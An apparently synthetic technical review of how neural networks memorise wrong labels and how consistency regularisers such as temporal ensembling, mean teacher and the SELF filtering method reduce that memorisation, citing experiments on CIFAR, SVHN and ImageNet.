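# Regularisers that reduce memorisation of wrong labels: temporal ensembling, mean teacher, virtual adversarial training and mixup

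## How neural networks come to memorise wrong labels

The large labelled datasets used to train image and text classifiers almost always contain some wrong labels. A crowd worker may label a truck as a car, or a web search for one animal may return photographs of another. A deep neural network that trains long enough on such data reproduces the wrong labels along with the right ones, and its predictions on new examples get worse. Researchers call it memorisation when a network fits a label that the rest of the data gives no reason to predict.

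A regulariser is a change to the loss or the training data that makes some solutions harder to reach. The regularisers covered here leave wrong labels in place but make them harder to fit. Temporal ensembling, mean teacher and virtual adversarial training penalise a network for giving different predictions on altered versions of the same input. Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples and their labels. How much these methods can help depends on why networks memorise and when in training they do it.

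### Why training fits every label

A classifier with K classes computes a score z(k) for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The cross-entropy loss then compares these probabilities with the given label y. It equals −log p(y), which is zero when the network puts all its probability on y and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss over all examples in small steps, each usually computed from a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

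The average cross-entropy loss treats right and wrong labels alike. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.05. The loss is 0.11 if the label is "cat" and 3.00 if the label is "dog". The gradient with respect to the score of the labelled class is p(y) − 1, so its magnitude is 0.95 for the wrong label and only 0.10 for the right one. Once a network predicts most true classes well, mislabelled examples account for most of the remaining loss, and further training mostly fits them. The average loss approaches zero only if the network predicts every given label, including the wrong ones, with near certainty.

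A network needs enough capacity to memorise wrong labels, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks have it in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random class and trained the networks with unchanged settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about chance level. When trained on the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels.

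Zhang et al. (2017) proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 training set, this is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network they trained.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why a lack of capacity cannot be the reason these networks predict well after training on true labels. If they could express only simple functions, their training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not. Standard regularisers do not explain the good predictions either. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. However, a small AlexNet, an older convolutional design, failed to converge on random labels once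 Zhang and colleagues turned weight decay on.

### Simple patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined how learning proceeds during training. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and misclassified others in nearly every run. When random pixels replaced the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as they would by chance. Real examples share patterns, and every run learns the same easy ones first.

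Next they replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random ones. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Over the same period, the share of images whose predicted class flipped under a tiny change to the pixels rose sharply, which suggests that the network was learning a more complex boundary between the classes.

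Arpit and colleagues published these results mostly as curves. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, report numbers for the same pattern on MNIST. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate. The noise rate ρ is the share of labels replaced, in this experiment always with a wrong class.

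| Noise rate ρ | Mislabelled examples predicted as their true class, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

At epoch 5 the network reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epochs 18 to 23 the network had memorised half of the wrong labels. The phase before memorisation is called early learning, and it has been proved to occur even in a linear model. The final accuracies were close to the share of right labels, which is about the accuracy you would get by copying the label of a random training image of the same digit.

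Early learning does not always occur. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, computing every step on the whole training set instead of a small batch. The replacement labels were again always wrong. In the first epochs the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones. A three-layer network trained on MNIST with full batches did the same. Liu and Lu attribute this to a larger gradient signal from each mislabelled example. Methods that rely on early learning therefore depend partly on how the network is trained.

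Liu and Lu's networks learned the rule even with 80% of the labels wrong, and memorising the labels did not destroy it. The full network's output followed the memorised labels, but test accuracy became nearly perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights.

### Kinds of wrong label

How much a learner can recover depends on how the errors are distributed across classes. A transition matrix usually describes this distribution, and its entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls noise symmetric if the errors spread evenly over the other classes and asymmetric if some wrong classes are more likely than others. Asymmetric noise imitates confusion between similar things. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) notes that annotators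 may mistake a truck for an automobile when the image is small. Experiments on CIFAR-10 also relabel birds as planes and deer as horses.

In both kinds of noise, the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the individual example. Under instance-dependent noise it does, so a blurred photo of a truck is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes instance-dependent noise as better suited to modelling real annotation errors.

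For symmetric noise, the noise rate alone is ambiguous. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) distinguishes experiments that draw the replacement label from all classes from those that exclude the true class. With ten classes and a noise rate ρ of 80%, a cat image keeps its original label with probability 20%. If the draw includes the true class, the image is also randomly reassigned the label "cat" with probability 8%, so on average 28% of cat images are labelled "cat" and 8% are given each of the other labels. If the draw excludes the true class, the figures are 20% and 8.9%.

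Whether or not the random draw of labels includes the true class, that class is still the most common label on average, so a learner that pools similar images can identify it if the groups are large enough. When the draw includes the true class, "cat" leads any given wrong class among 100 similar cats by 20 labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. Among ten cats, the average lead is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so a wrong class will often come out ahead.

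The same arithmetic shows why a network goes on to memorise labels. If it made the same prediction for every cat, its best option would be those proportions, 0.28 for "cat" and 0.08 for each other class. Its average loss would then be 2.17, hardly below the 2.30 of a uniform guess, whereas memorising every label would reduce it to zero. With noise this heavy, the pattern that matters for new data accounts for only 0.13 of the possible 2.30 reduction in loss, and memorisation accounts for the rest.

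Pooling labels across similar images tolerates less asymmetric noise than symmetric noise. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the true label stops being the most common at ρ = 50%. Under symmetric noise over ten classes, it remains the most common until ρ reaches 90%, or 100% if the draw includes the true class. Instance-dependent noise can make pooling fail at much lower noise rates, because similar images are mislabelled together. For example, "automobile" may be the most common label in a group of blurred trucks.

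### Measuring memorisation

Experimenters who corrupt labels on purpose keep the true ones, so they can check how the network handled each example. They usually report both the best test accuracy over all epochs and the accuracy at the end of training, measured against true labels. The gap between the two is the accuracy lost late in training, which is 31 points at ρ = 40% in the table above. The best figure overstates a method's performance because picking the right epoch requires clean labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that reporting it rigorously requires a second, untouched test set.

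A regulariser could also close that gap by stopping the network from learning much at all. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) therefore reports training error separately for right and wrong labels. A high error on the wrong labels means that the network has not memorised them. The experiment replaced half of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, using a procedure modelled on the earlier random-label experiments, in which a redraw can return the true class. Ordinary training memorised nearly all the labels, ending with errors of 0.26% on the right ones and 0.64% on the wrong ones.

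Baygorrea and Gomes track the share of mislabelled examples predicted as the wrong label and the share predicted as the true class. These need not add up to one, because the network can also predict a third class, as it did for 36% of these examples at ρ = 80%, around epoch 16. Matching a wrong label also doesn't always count as memorisation. When they relabelled 40% of the examples of each digit as the next digit up, the network matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch, but a network that confused neighbouring digits regardless of which examples were mislabelled would have matched 19%.

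### Why some memorisation is useful

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation the same way for correct and wrong labels. The definition compares many networks trained with an example to many trained without it. The amount of memorisation is the difference between the two groups in the probability of predicting that example's label. By this definition, networks memorise correct labels too, and Feldman argues that they have to.

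In this argument, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. Many are rare, so a training set of n examples contains some subpopulations only once. Memorising that single example improves predictions on the whole subpopulation if it makes up about 1/n of all data, but gains nothing if the example is an outlier that will never recur. A learner cannot tell from one example which case it faces, so it does best to memorise the example either way.

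Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations. A learner that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%.

Whether a learner should memorise a wrong label depends on the similar examples in the dataset. If many of them have the right label, the learner can infer it, and memorising the wrong one is useless or harmful. If there are no similar examples and the given label is still the most likely to be correct, the learner should memorise it, even if it is wrong. Feldman's argument is about datasets whose labels are mostly correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorisation can lower accuracy at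 high noise rates.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but the memorised set also contains outliers and mislabelled images. Stronger evidence comes from CIFAR-100, where they found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image. Removing the training images in those pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and almost all of the loss was on the paired test images.

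Arpit and colleagues tested regularisers and found that dropout, especially combined with adversarial training, reduced the fitting of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. Feldman replies that nearly all of those regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, so the regularisers had not prevented the memorisation that matters for test accuracy. Only two regularisers, both of which corrupted the input, limited training accuracy on real labels to about 97%, and with those two, less fitting of random labels was accompanied by lower test accuracy.

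Later evidence is mixed on whether reducing memorisation improves test accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an extra random label and penalised the network whenever a small added layer could predict that label from the network's internal features. The penalty reduced this measure of memorisation to chance level on both datasets tested. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, even under a weak penalty.

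## Temporal ensembling: training against an average of past predictions

Early in training, a network predicts the true class of many mislabelled images, but later it learns to predict the wrong labels instead. Keeping the network close to its earlier predictions might therefore slow memorisation. Temporal ensembling does this by adding a loss term that penalises the network for moving away from an average of its past outputs.

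Laine and Aila (2017), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, designed the method for semi-supervised learning rather than for wrong labels. In semi-supervised learning most training images have no label, and the second term lets the network learn from them. The term does not use labels, so it applies equally to images whose labels are wrong.

### The Π-model: two passes over one image

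Laine and Aila first describe a simpler method, the Π-model, which stores no past predictions. At each training step it runs every image in the batch through the network twice, with the same weights but different random disturbances. Augmentation shifts the image by up to two pixels, an input layer adds Gaussian noise, and dropout switches off a random half of the units at two points in the network. Any difference between the two outputs therefore comes from these disturbances.

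Let p(k) be the probability of class k from the first pass and q(k) the probability from the second. The loss for an image with label y is

−log p(y) + (w/K) · {[p(1) − q(1)]² + … + [p(K) − q(K)]²}

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, which applies only to labelled images. The second part is the consistency term, weighted by w.

The consistency term penalises differences in the predicted probabilities even when both passes predict the same class. Suppose one pass gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the other gives 0.60 and 0.35, and the remaining eight classes have the same probabilities in both. Both passes predict "cat", but with w = 30 the consistency term is 0.54, about five times the cross-entropy of the first pass if "cat" is the label. Laine and Aila also tried cross-entropy to measure disagreement and found that the squared difference gave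 slightly but consistently better results.

The weight w has to start near zero. It rises over the first 80 epochs in proportion to exp[−5(1 − T)²], where T goes from 0 to 1, so it is at 29% of its maximum halfway through the ramp-up. Laine and Aila found that with a faster ramp-up, the network easily gets stuck in a degenerate solution that does not classify the images in any meaningful way. Such solutions exist because a network that gives every image the same output is perfectly consistent, so the network must learn from the labels to tell the classes apart before the consistency term can help.

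### From a second pass to a running average

The Π-model needs two passes per image, and its target comes from a single disturbed pass, so it is noisy. Temporal ensembling replaces the second pass with a stored average. For each training image it keeps a list Z of K numbers, initially zero, and updates it after every epoch with that epoch's output p:

Z ← βZ + (1 − β)p

q = Z / (1 − β^t)

Here t is the number of epochs completed and q is the target for the next epoch. The division corrects for Z starting at zero. With β = 0.6, the value Laine and Aila used throughout, Z after one epoch is 0.4 times the first output, and dividing by 0.4 restores it. After two epochs, the target is 0.375 times the first output plus 0.625 times the second. No target exists during the first epoch, so w is zero then.

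Each image now needs one pass per epoch, which makes training about twice as fast, but the method must store one number per class for every training image. That is about 730,000 numbers for SVHN, a set of 73,257 small photographs of house numbers labelled by their central digit. For ImageNet it would be 1.28 billion. The targets also change only once per epoch, a delay that mean teacher avoids by averaging weights instead of predictions.

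With 500 labelled SVHN images and the rest unlabelled, temporal ensembling reduced the error rate from 31.59% to 5.12%, compared with 6.65% for the Π-model. With every label available, the gains were much smaller. The error rate was 2.88% for ordinary training, 2.74% for temporal ensembling and 2.54% for the Π-model. Laine and Aila took the improvement on fully labelled data as a sign that training for consistency gives some resistance to ambiguous labels, and then tested it on wrong labels.

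### The test with random labels

"Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning" tests the method on wrong labels by giving a random label to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the SVHN training images and training for 300 epochs. Ordinary training lost accuracy even at 20%, and the drop grew quickly once half or more of the labels were random. Temporal ensembling was almost unaffected at 50% and kept its accuracy above 90% with 80% of the labels randomised.

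Laine and Aila do not specify whether a random label could equal the true one. Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro (2021), in *Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels*, point out that many studies allow this, so fewer labels are wrong than the stated percentages suggest. The difference matters most for the 90% run. If random labels can be correct, 19% of the images of a digit have the right label and 9% have each of the others. If they can't, all ten labels are equally common for each digit, and no method could learn from them which digit is which.

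Accuracy above 90% under such heavy noise is striking, but the test was narrow. It used one dataset with one kind of noise, spread evenly over the classes, and the only baseline was ordinary training. Laine and Aila discuss an earlier method for wrong labels, bootstrapping, which trains on a blend of the given label and the network's previous output, but they did not compare against it. They also did not report a run of the Π-model, so the test cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of consistency in general. The high accuracy implies that memorisation did little damage, but they did not measure how much occurred by counting the wrong training labels the network reproduced.

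The choice of w is a more serious limitation. In most of their other experiments, Laine and Aila set its maximum to 30. In the wrong-label test, they used 300 when 0% or 20% of the labels were random and 3,000 when half or more were. Someone with a real dataset would not know which value to choose without an estimate of the noise rate or a set of clean labels to tune on.

Raising the maximum also makes the consistency term strong much earlier. With a maximum of 3,000, w is about 65 at epoch 10, more than twice the usual maximum. The learning rate follows the same slow ramp, so the network's weight updates are still small. In the successful runs, the consistency term therefore restrained the network from early in training, before it had much chance to fit individual labels.

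### Why flat predictions could resist wrong labels

Laine and Aila explain the result by the shape of the function the network learns. The consistency term encourages this function to be flat around every training image, so that small disturbances leave the output unchanged. The cross-entropy term pulls the function's value at each labelled image towards that image's label. If the function is flat around many neighbouring images, they merge into a cluster with a common output, which all the labels in the cluster influence. The correct labels determine this output as long as they are in excess.

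This is the pooling of similar images described earlier, and it again needs the true label to be the most common one in each group. Images of one class also have to be close enough together, in the network's internal features if not in their pixels, for flatness to join them without joining other classes. SVHN with evenly spread noise suits these assumptions well. It averages about 7,300 training images per digit. If 80% of the labels are redrawn from all ten digits, about 2,050 of those images have the right label and fewer than 600 have any given wrong label.

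Instance-dependent noise, as with the blurred trucks, breaks these assumptions, and flatness would then spread the error to correctly labelled blurred images. A strong consistency term may also merge the rare but correctly labelled images that Feldman wants a network to memorise into larger clusters with different labels.

The explanation also has a gap, because the consistency term never compares two different training images. If a network labels one 3 as a "5" under every shift and every dropout mask, the Π-model does not penalise this. Flatness around single images produces clusters only if the network cannot easily treat one image as an exception, either because the disturbances reach far enough or because the network shares enough features between images. Laine and Aila offer the explanation as a belief and did not test it separately.

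### How long the target remembers

Temporal ensembling resists memorising wrong labels in a second way that the Π-model does not. Its target averages the network's predictions from earlier epochs, so when the network starts to fit a wrong label, the consistency loss penalises it for departing from those predictions.

With β = 0.6, past predictions fade quickly from the target. Suppose a network has long predicted an image's true class with near certainty and then switches completely to the wrong label. The old prediction makes up 60% of the target after one epoch, 36% after two and 22% after three. From the second epoch on, the target favours the wrong label, and the consistency term reinforces the mistake. With β = 0.9, the old prediction would make up more than half of the target for six epochs.

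Such a short memory also limits how well averaging can smooth out fluctuating predictions. *SELF* (2019), a method that uses averaged predictions to filter out suspect labels, gives the example of a cat labelled as a tiger. Training on other cats pulls the prediction towards "cat", while the wrong label regularly pulls it back to "tiger", so the output of any single epoch is unreliable. If the network predicted "cat" in two epochs out of every three, an average with β = 0.6 would still favour "tiger", at 51%, after each epoch that predicted "tiger". With β = 0.9, "tiger" would be at 37%.

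A complete switch is the extreme case, because the consistency term resists it from the start. How strongly it does so depends on w, and a simplified calculation suggests why Laine and Aila needed such large values. Take a photograph of a 3 with the label "5", and suppose the network divides its probability between these two digits only. Let p be the probability it gives to "5", and s the probability that the target gives to "5". With ten classes the loss is

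−log p + (w/5)(p − s)²

and it is smallest where p(p − s) = 2.5/w. If the target is initially certain of the true digit, s is zero and p settles at 29% for w = 30, at 9% for w = 300 and at 3% for w = 3,000. In all three cases the network still predicts a 3.

At the end of each epoch, the target s moves 40% of the way towards p, which lets p rise a little further in the next epoch. If this continues, the prediction changes to "5" after about 5 epochs with w = 30, 40 epochs with w = 300 and 380 epochs with w = 3,000. Laine and Aila trained for 300 epochs, so their training would have ended before the change at w = 3,000.

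The calculation leaves out the ramp-up and the influence of other images of 3s, and it assumes the network reaches the lowest possible loss in every epoch, so a real network should drift more slowly. But this kind of running average only delays learning the wrong label, unless something else, such as the labels of similar images, keeps pulling the prediction back.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) report such a failure in *Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning*. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced by a wrong class. Unlike the original loss, theirs is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a blend of the given label and the averaged prediction. With β = 0.6, the network learned the simple patterns and then overfitted severely once the learning rate dropped. With β = 0.9, it learned more slowly at first because poor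 predictions from the first epochs stayed in the average for longer.

Wu and colleagues got better results by using only the previous epoch's prediction. They argue that the network resists a wrong label because of the difference between the earlier prediction and the current one. A lower learning rate makes the network change less per epoch, which shrinks that difference while the label still pulls the prediction towards it. Under heavier noise, even their version memorised wrong labels until they added a step that sharpens the stored predictions. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) likewise found that pulling predictions towards a running average is not enough, and changes the form of the regularisation term.

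### Overfitting in adversarial training

Researchers later used averaged targets in adversarial training on data whose labels are mostly correct. Adversarial training makes a network robust to small, deliberate changes in its input. For each training image, it searches for the perturbation no larger than ε that raises the loss the most, then trains the network on the perturbed image. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on test images perturbed by such an attack, typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while accuracy on the perturbed training images keeps rising.

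Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute this decline to memorising overconfident labels. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and after a perturbation the evidence for the labelled class may be weak. A label that assigns 100% probability to that class is then inappropriate, and they call it noisy even where the class is right. In support, they found no decline when ε was small. Two networks trained from different random starts also had high losses on largely the same images, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses, where 1 would mean an identical order.

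Their remedy adds a temporal-ensembling term that pulls the output for the perturbed image towards the average of past predictions for the original image. They set β to 0.9 and w to 30. Because their formula does not divide by the number of classes, that w corresponds to 300 on Laine and Aila's scale for CIFAR-10.

The table gives the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. It shows accuracy under a ten-step search and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The best epoch is the one with the highest test accuracy under the ten-step attack.

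| Training method | Ten-step attack, best epoch | Ten-step attack, final epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 52.64% | 44.92% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| With label smoothing | 53.70% | 48.90% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| With co-teaching | 51.27% | 50.52% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| With self-adaptive training | 53.81% | 53.31% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
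| With distillation and weight averaging | 54.89% | 53.80% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.79% | 54.83% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Temporal ensembling reduced the late decline under the ten-step attack from 7.7 points to 1.0. This accounts for most of its advantage at the end of training, since accuracy at the best epoch improved by only about 3 points. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of every label's probability to the other classes, helped much less. Co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other, limited the decline but reached lower accuracy, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the loss of training data. Under AutoAttack, two of the alternatives scored slightly higher than temporal ensembling. One of them, self-adaptive training, also uses a moving average of predictions.

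The method lowered final accuracy on unperturbed images from 84.82% to 82.79%. It was also less effective in a larger network with 34 layers, which still lost 2.7 points late in training, compared with 6.3 without the extra term. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested temporal ensembling on another large network, where it raised robust accuracy under a strong attack only from 51.8% to 52.84%. The paper's own method, which softens each label in proportion to how often the network misclassified the image during the first 90 epochs, reached 53.98%.

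Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that noisy labels cause the decline. Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that were hardest to learn, and robust accuracy stayed about the same throughout training. When they did this to the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy fell steadily. The original labels of the hardest images therefore helped robust accuracy no more than random ones did, which suggests that memorising these images is harmful whatever their labels. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 87.19% to 84.70%.

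*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that no unified account yet explains why softened labels help. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, propose an explanation based on the limits of the network. They trained 60 networks with 18 layers, using six training methods, and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, even at their best epochs. With a much larger architecture, the number fell to 1,559, so wrong labels cannot be the main reason the smaller networks failed on these images.

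They then trained networks to imitate the outputs of a robust teacher. The student's robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points late in training when the teacher was confident about the images the student could not learn, but by only 0.5 points when the teacher was uncertain about them. An average of past predictions may well act like the uncertain teacher, because a network that has not learned an image tends to spread its probability over several classes.

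## Mean teacher: training against an average of past weights

Temporal ensembling updates each image's target only once per epoch, so on a large dataset the targets lag far behind the network. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, removed this delay by averaging the network's weights instead of its predictions. Their method, mean teacher, keeps a second network whose weights are a running average of the first's, and penalises the first network when its predictions differ from the second's. They designed it for datasets with few labels, and most of the evidence on wrong labels comes from later work, which either combined mean teacher with a filter for suspect labels or studied weight averaging by itself.

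### How the student and the teacher interact

The network in training is the student and the averaged copy is the teacher. Each training step has four parts:

1. Both networks process every image in the batch, each with its own random shift, input noise and dropout.
2. The loss adds the student's cross-entropy on the given labels to w times the mean squared difference between the two networks' probabilities.
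3. Gradient descent updates the student's weights θ and treats the teacher's output as a constant.
4. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's: θ′ ← βθ′ + (1 − β)θ.

If β were 0, the teacher would be identical to the student, and the method would be a variant of the Π-model. Tarvainen and Valpola set β to 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps, while w rises from zero, and to 0.999 afterwards. With β = 0.99, half of the average is replaced in 69 steps; with β = 0.999, this takes 693. The student improves quickly at first, so its old weights should soon drop out of the average. Later the student changes less, and averaging over more steps smooths out more of the fluctuation between batches.

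Updating at every step matters most for large datasets. With batches of 400 images, one pass through ImageNet takes 3,200 steps, and temporal ensembling would leave every target unchanged for that long. Recomputing all targets at shorter, fixed intervals is impractical because the work per epoch would grow with the square of the number of images. The mean teacher update takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the dataset. Mean teacher also works on a data stream in which no image repeats, and it stores one extra set of weights instead of a prediction for every image. However, like the Π-model, it needs two forward passes per image.

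Mean teacher updates its average more often than temporal ensembling does, but it does not retain old values for longer. On SVHN, with batches of 100, an epoch takes 733 steps, after which the old weights make up 48% of the teacher at β = 0.999. In temporal ensembling with β = 0.6, the old predictions make up 60% of the target after an epoch. The comparison is rough because a network's output is not proportional to its weights, but it suggests that the mean teacher also follows within a few epochs once the student starts to fit a wrong label.

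### Confirmation bias

When the teacher's prediction is wrong, the consistency term trains the student to repeat the mistake. Tarvainen and Valpola call this confirmation bias. If the consistency weight w is too large, the loss penalises the student more for disagreeing with the teacher than for misclassifying the image, and the student stops learning anything new.

A mean teacher has little ability to correct such mistakes because it consists entirely of the student's own past weights. *Dual Student* (2019) found that the distance between the teacher and the student approached zero as training went on. It also tracked the predictions for a single image over many epochs and found that a student with a mean teacher could not correct its wrong prediction, whereas two students with independent weights, trained together, could. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student that imitates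 a biased teacher can inherit the teacher's errors even when data is abundant.

The same resistance can be useful when labels are wrong. As in temporal ensembling, the target at first delays memorisation of a wrong label and later reinforces it. The bias therefore helps or harms depending on what the network had learned before the consistency term became strong.

Using the teacher to judge training examples, without copying its predictions, can limit the risk. *Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) gives less weight to examples whose updates conflict with a direction derived from an averaged teacher. With β = 0, the teacher was hardly better than using no teacher, and a larger β made it a more stable reference. The results support using the teacher as a reference direction but not as a source of correct labels.

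### Tests with few labels and with all labels

Mean teacher's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. With 500 labelled SVHN images, its error rate was 4.18%, compared with 6.83% for Tarvainen and Valpola's version of the Π-model. With all 73,257 labels, both methods had an error rate of 2.50%, compared with 2.75% for ordinary training, and their training curves were virtually identical. On CIFAR-10 with all labels, ordinary training did slightly better than either method, with an error rate of 5.82%, compared with 5.94% for mean teacher and 6.06% for the Π-model.

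Tarvainen and Valpola used averaged weights at test time for all of these networks, including those trained ordinarily. The differences therefore reflect the consistency term rather than the benefit of averaging. They are small when the networks are trained on a full set of accurate labels.

The paper contains no test with wrong labels. When Tarvainen and Valpola discuss why the squared difference worked better than other measures of disagreement, they assume that the given labels are accurate and that only the teacher's confidence needs discounting. The large gains with 500 labels are also weak evidence about noisy datasets, in which every image has a label that the student is trained to match.

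### SELF: dropping labels but keeping the images

A mean teacher leaves every wrong label in the cross-entropy term, where it goes on pulling the student towards the wrong class. The method in *SELF*, short for self-ensemble label filtering, removes labels that look suspect:

1. Train a mean teacher on all the labels and keep the version with the highest accuracy on a validation set.
2. Add that network's predictions for every training image to a running average.
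3. Keep a label only if it is the most probable class in the image's average. An image that loses its label stays in the consistency term.
4. Continue training with the remaining labels, then repeat from step 2 until validation accuracy stops improving.

Every round filters the original set of labels, so a label that an earlier round dropped by mistake can return. SELF does not estimate the correct label, which is difficult when there are many classes. *SELC*, a later method, does so by gradually replacing the given labels with averaged predictions.

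The main tests used a 26-layer residual network, with 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation, both at the same noise rate. The noise was symmetric, and a replacement label always differed from the true one. On CIFAR-10, SELF reached 93.70% accuracy at ρ = 40%, 93.15% at 60% and 69.91% at 80%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 71.98%, 66.21% and 42.09% respectively.

On CIFAR-100, SELF was less accurate under asymmetric noise, where 40% of the labels in each class were changed to the next class. With a 34-layer network, it reached 53.83% accuracy, compared with 66.71% under symmetric noise at the same rate. Ordinary training reached 42.74% under the asymmetric noise. SELF uses the network's predictions to filter labels, and asymmetric noise makes those predictions less reliable.

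Keeping the images whose labels are dropped matters mainly under heavy noise. Deleting them from the training set lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 93.4% at ρ = 40%, but from 69.91% to 59.98% at ρ = 80%. At ρ = 80%, a perfect filter would leave labels on only 9,000 of the 45,000 images. Mean teacher was designed for this setting, with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones.

### Mean teacher without the filter

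*SELF* reports accuracy with some components removed to show what each contributes. The row for mean teacher without filtering is the most direct evidence of how well the regulariser resists wrong labels when they all stay in the loss.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ρ = 40% | CIFAR-10, ρ = 80% | CIFAR-100, ρ = 40% | CIFAR-100, ρ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.20% | 41.37% | 53.18% | 19.92% |
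| Filtering without mean teacher | 87.35% | 49.58% | 61.40% | 23.42% |
| Mean teacher without filtering | 93.70% or 90.4% | 52.50% | 65.85% | 26.31% |
| Mean teacher, filtering without averaged predictions | 93.77% | 57.40% | 71.69% | 38.61% |
| Full method | 93.70% | 69.91% | 71.98% | 42.09% |

One cell has two values because the paper gives 93.70% in one comparison and 90.4% in another. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Learning Under Label Noise With Iterative Noise-Filtering* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2019), also gives both figures. Filtering added about 3 points on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 40% if the lower figure is right, and nothing if the higher one is.

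The result is clearer at ρ = 80%, where mean teacher alone gained 11 points over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, or 39% and 29% of the full method's gain. On ImageNet at ρ = 40%, Nguyen and colleagues found that a 50-layer network reached 56.25% accuracy with ordinary training, 62.96% with mean teacher alone and 71.31% with mean teacher plus filtering. They conclude that neither filtering nor consistency training is enough alone.

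An accuracy of 52.50% is far below the 90% that temporal ensembling exceeded on SVHN with 80% of the labels randomised. But photographs of objects are harder to classify than house numbers, and some of the random labels on SVHN may have been correct by chance. Laine and Aila also raised w, the weight of the consistency term, to 3,000 for heavy noise, whereas the CIFAR experiments with mean teacher kept it at 100 throughout. A larger w might have narrowed the gap to the full method.

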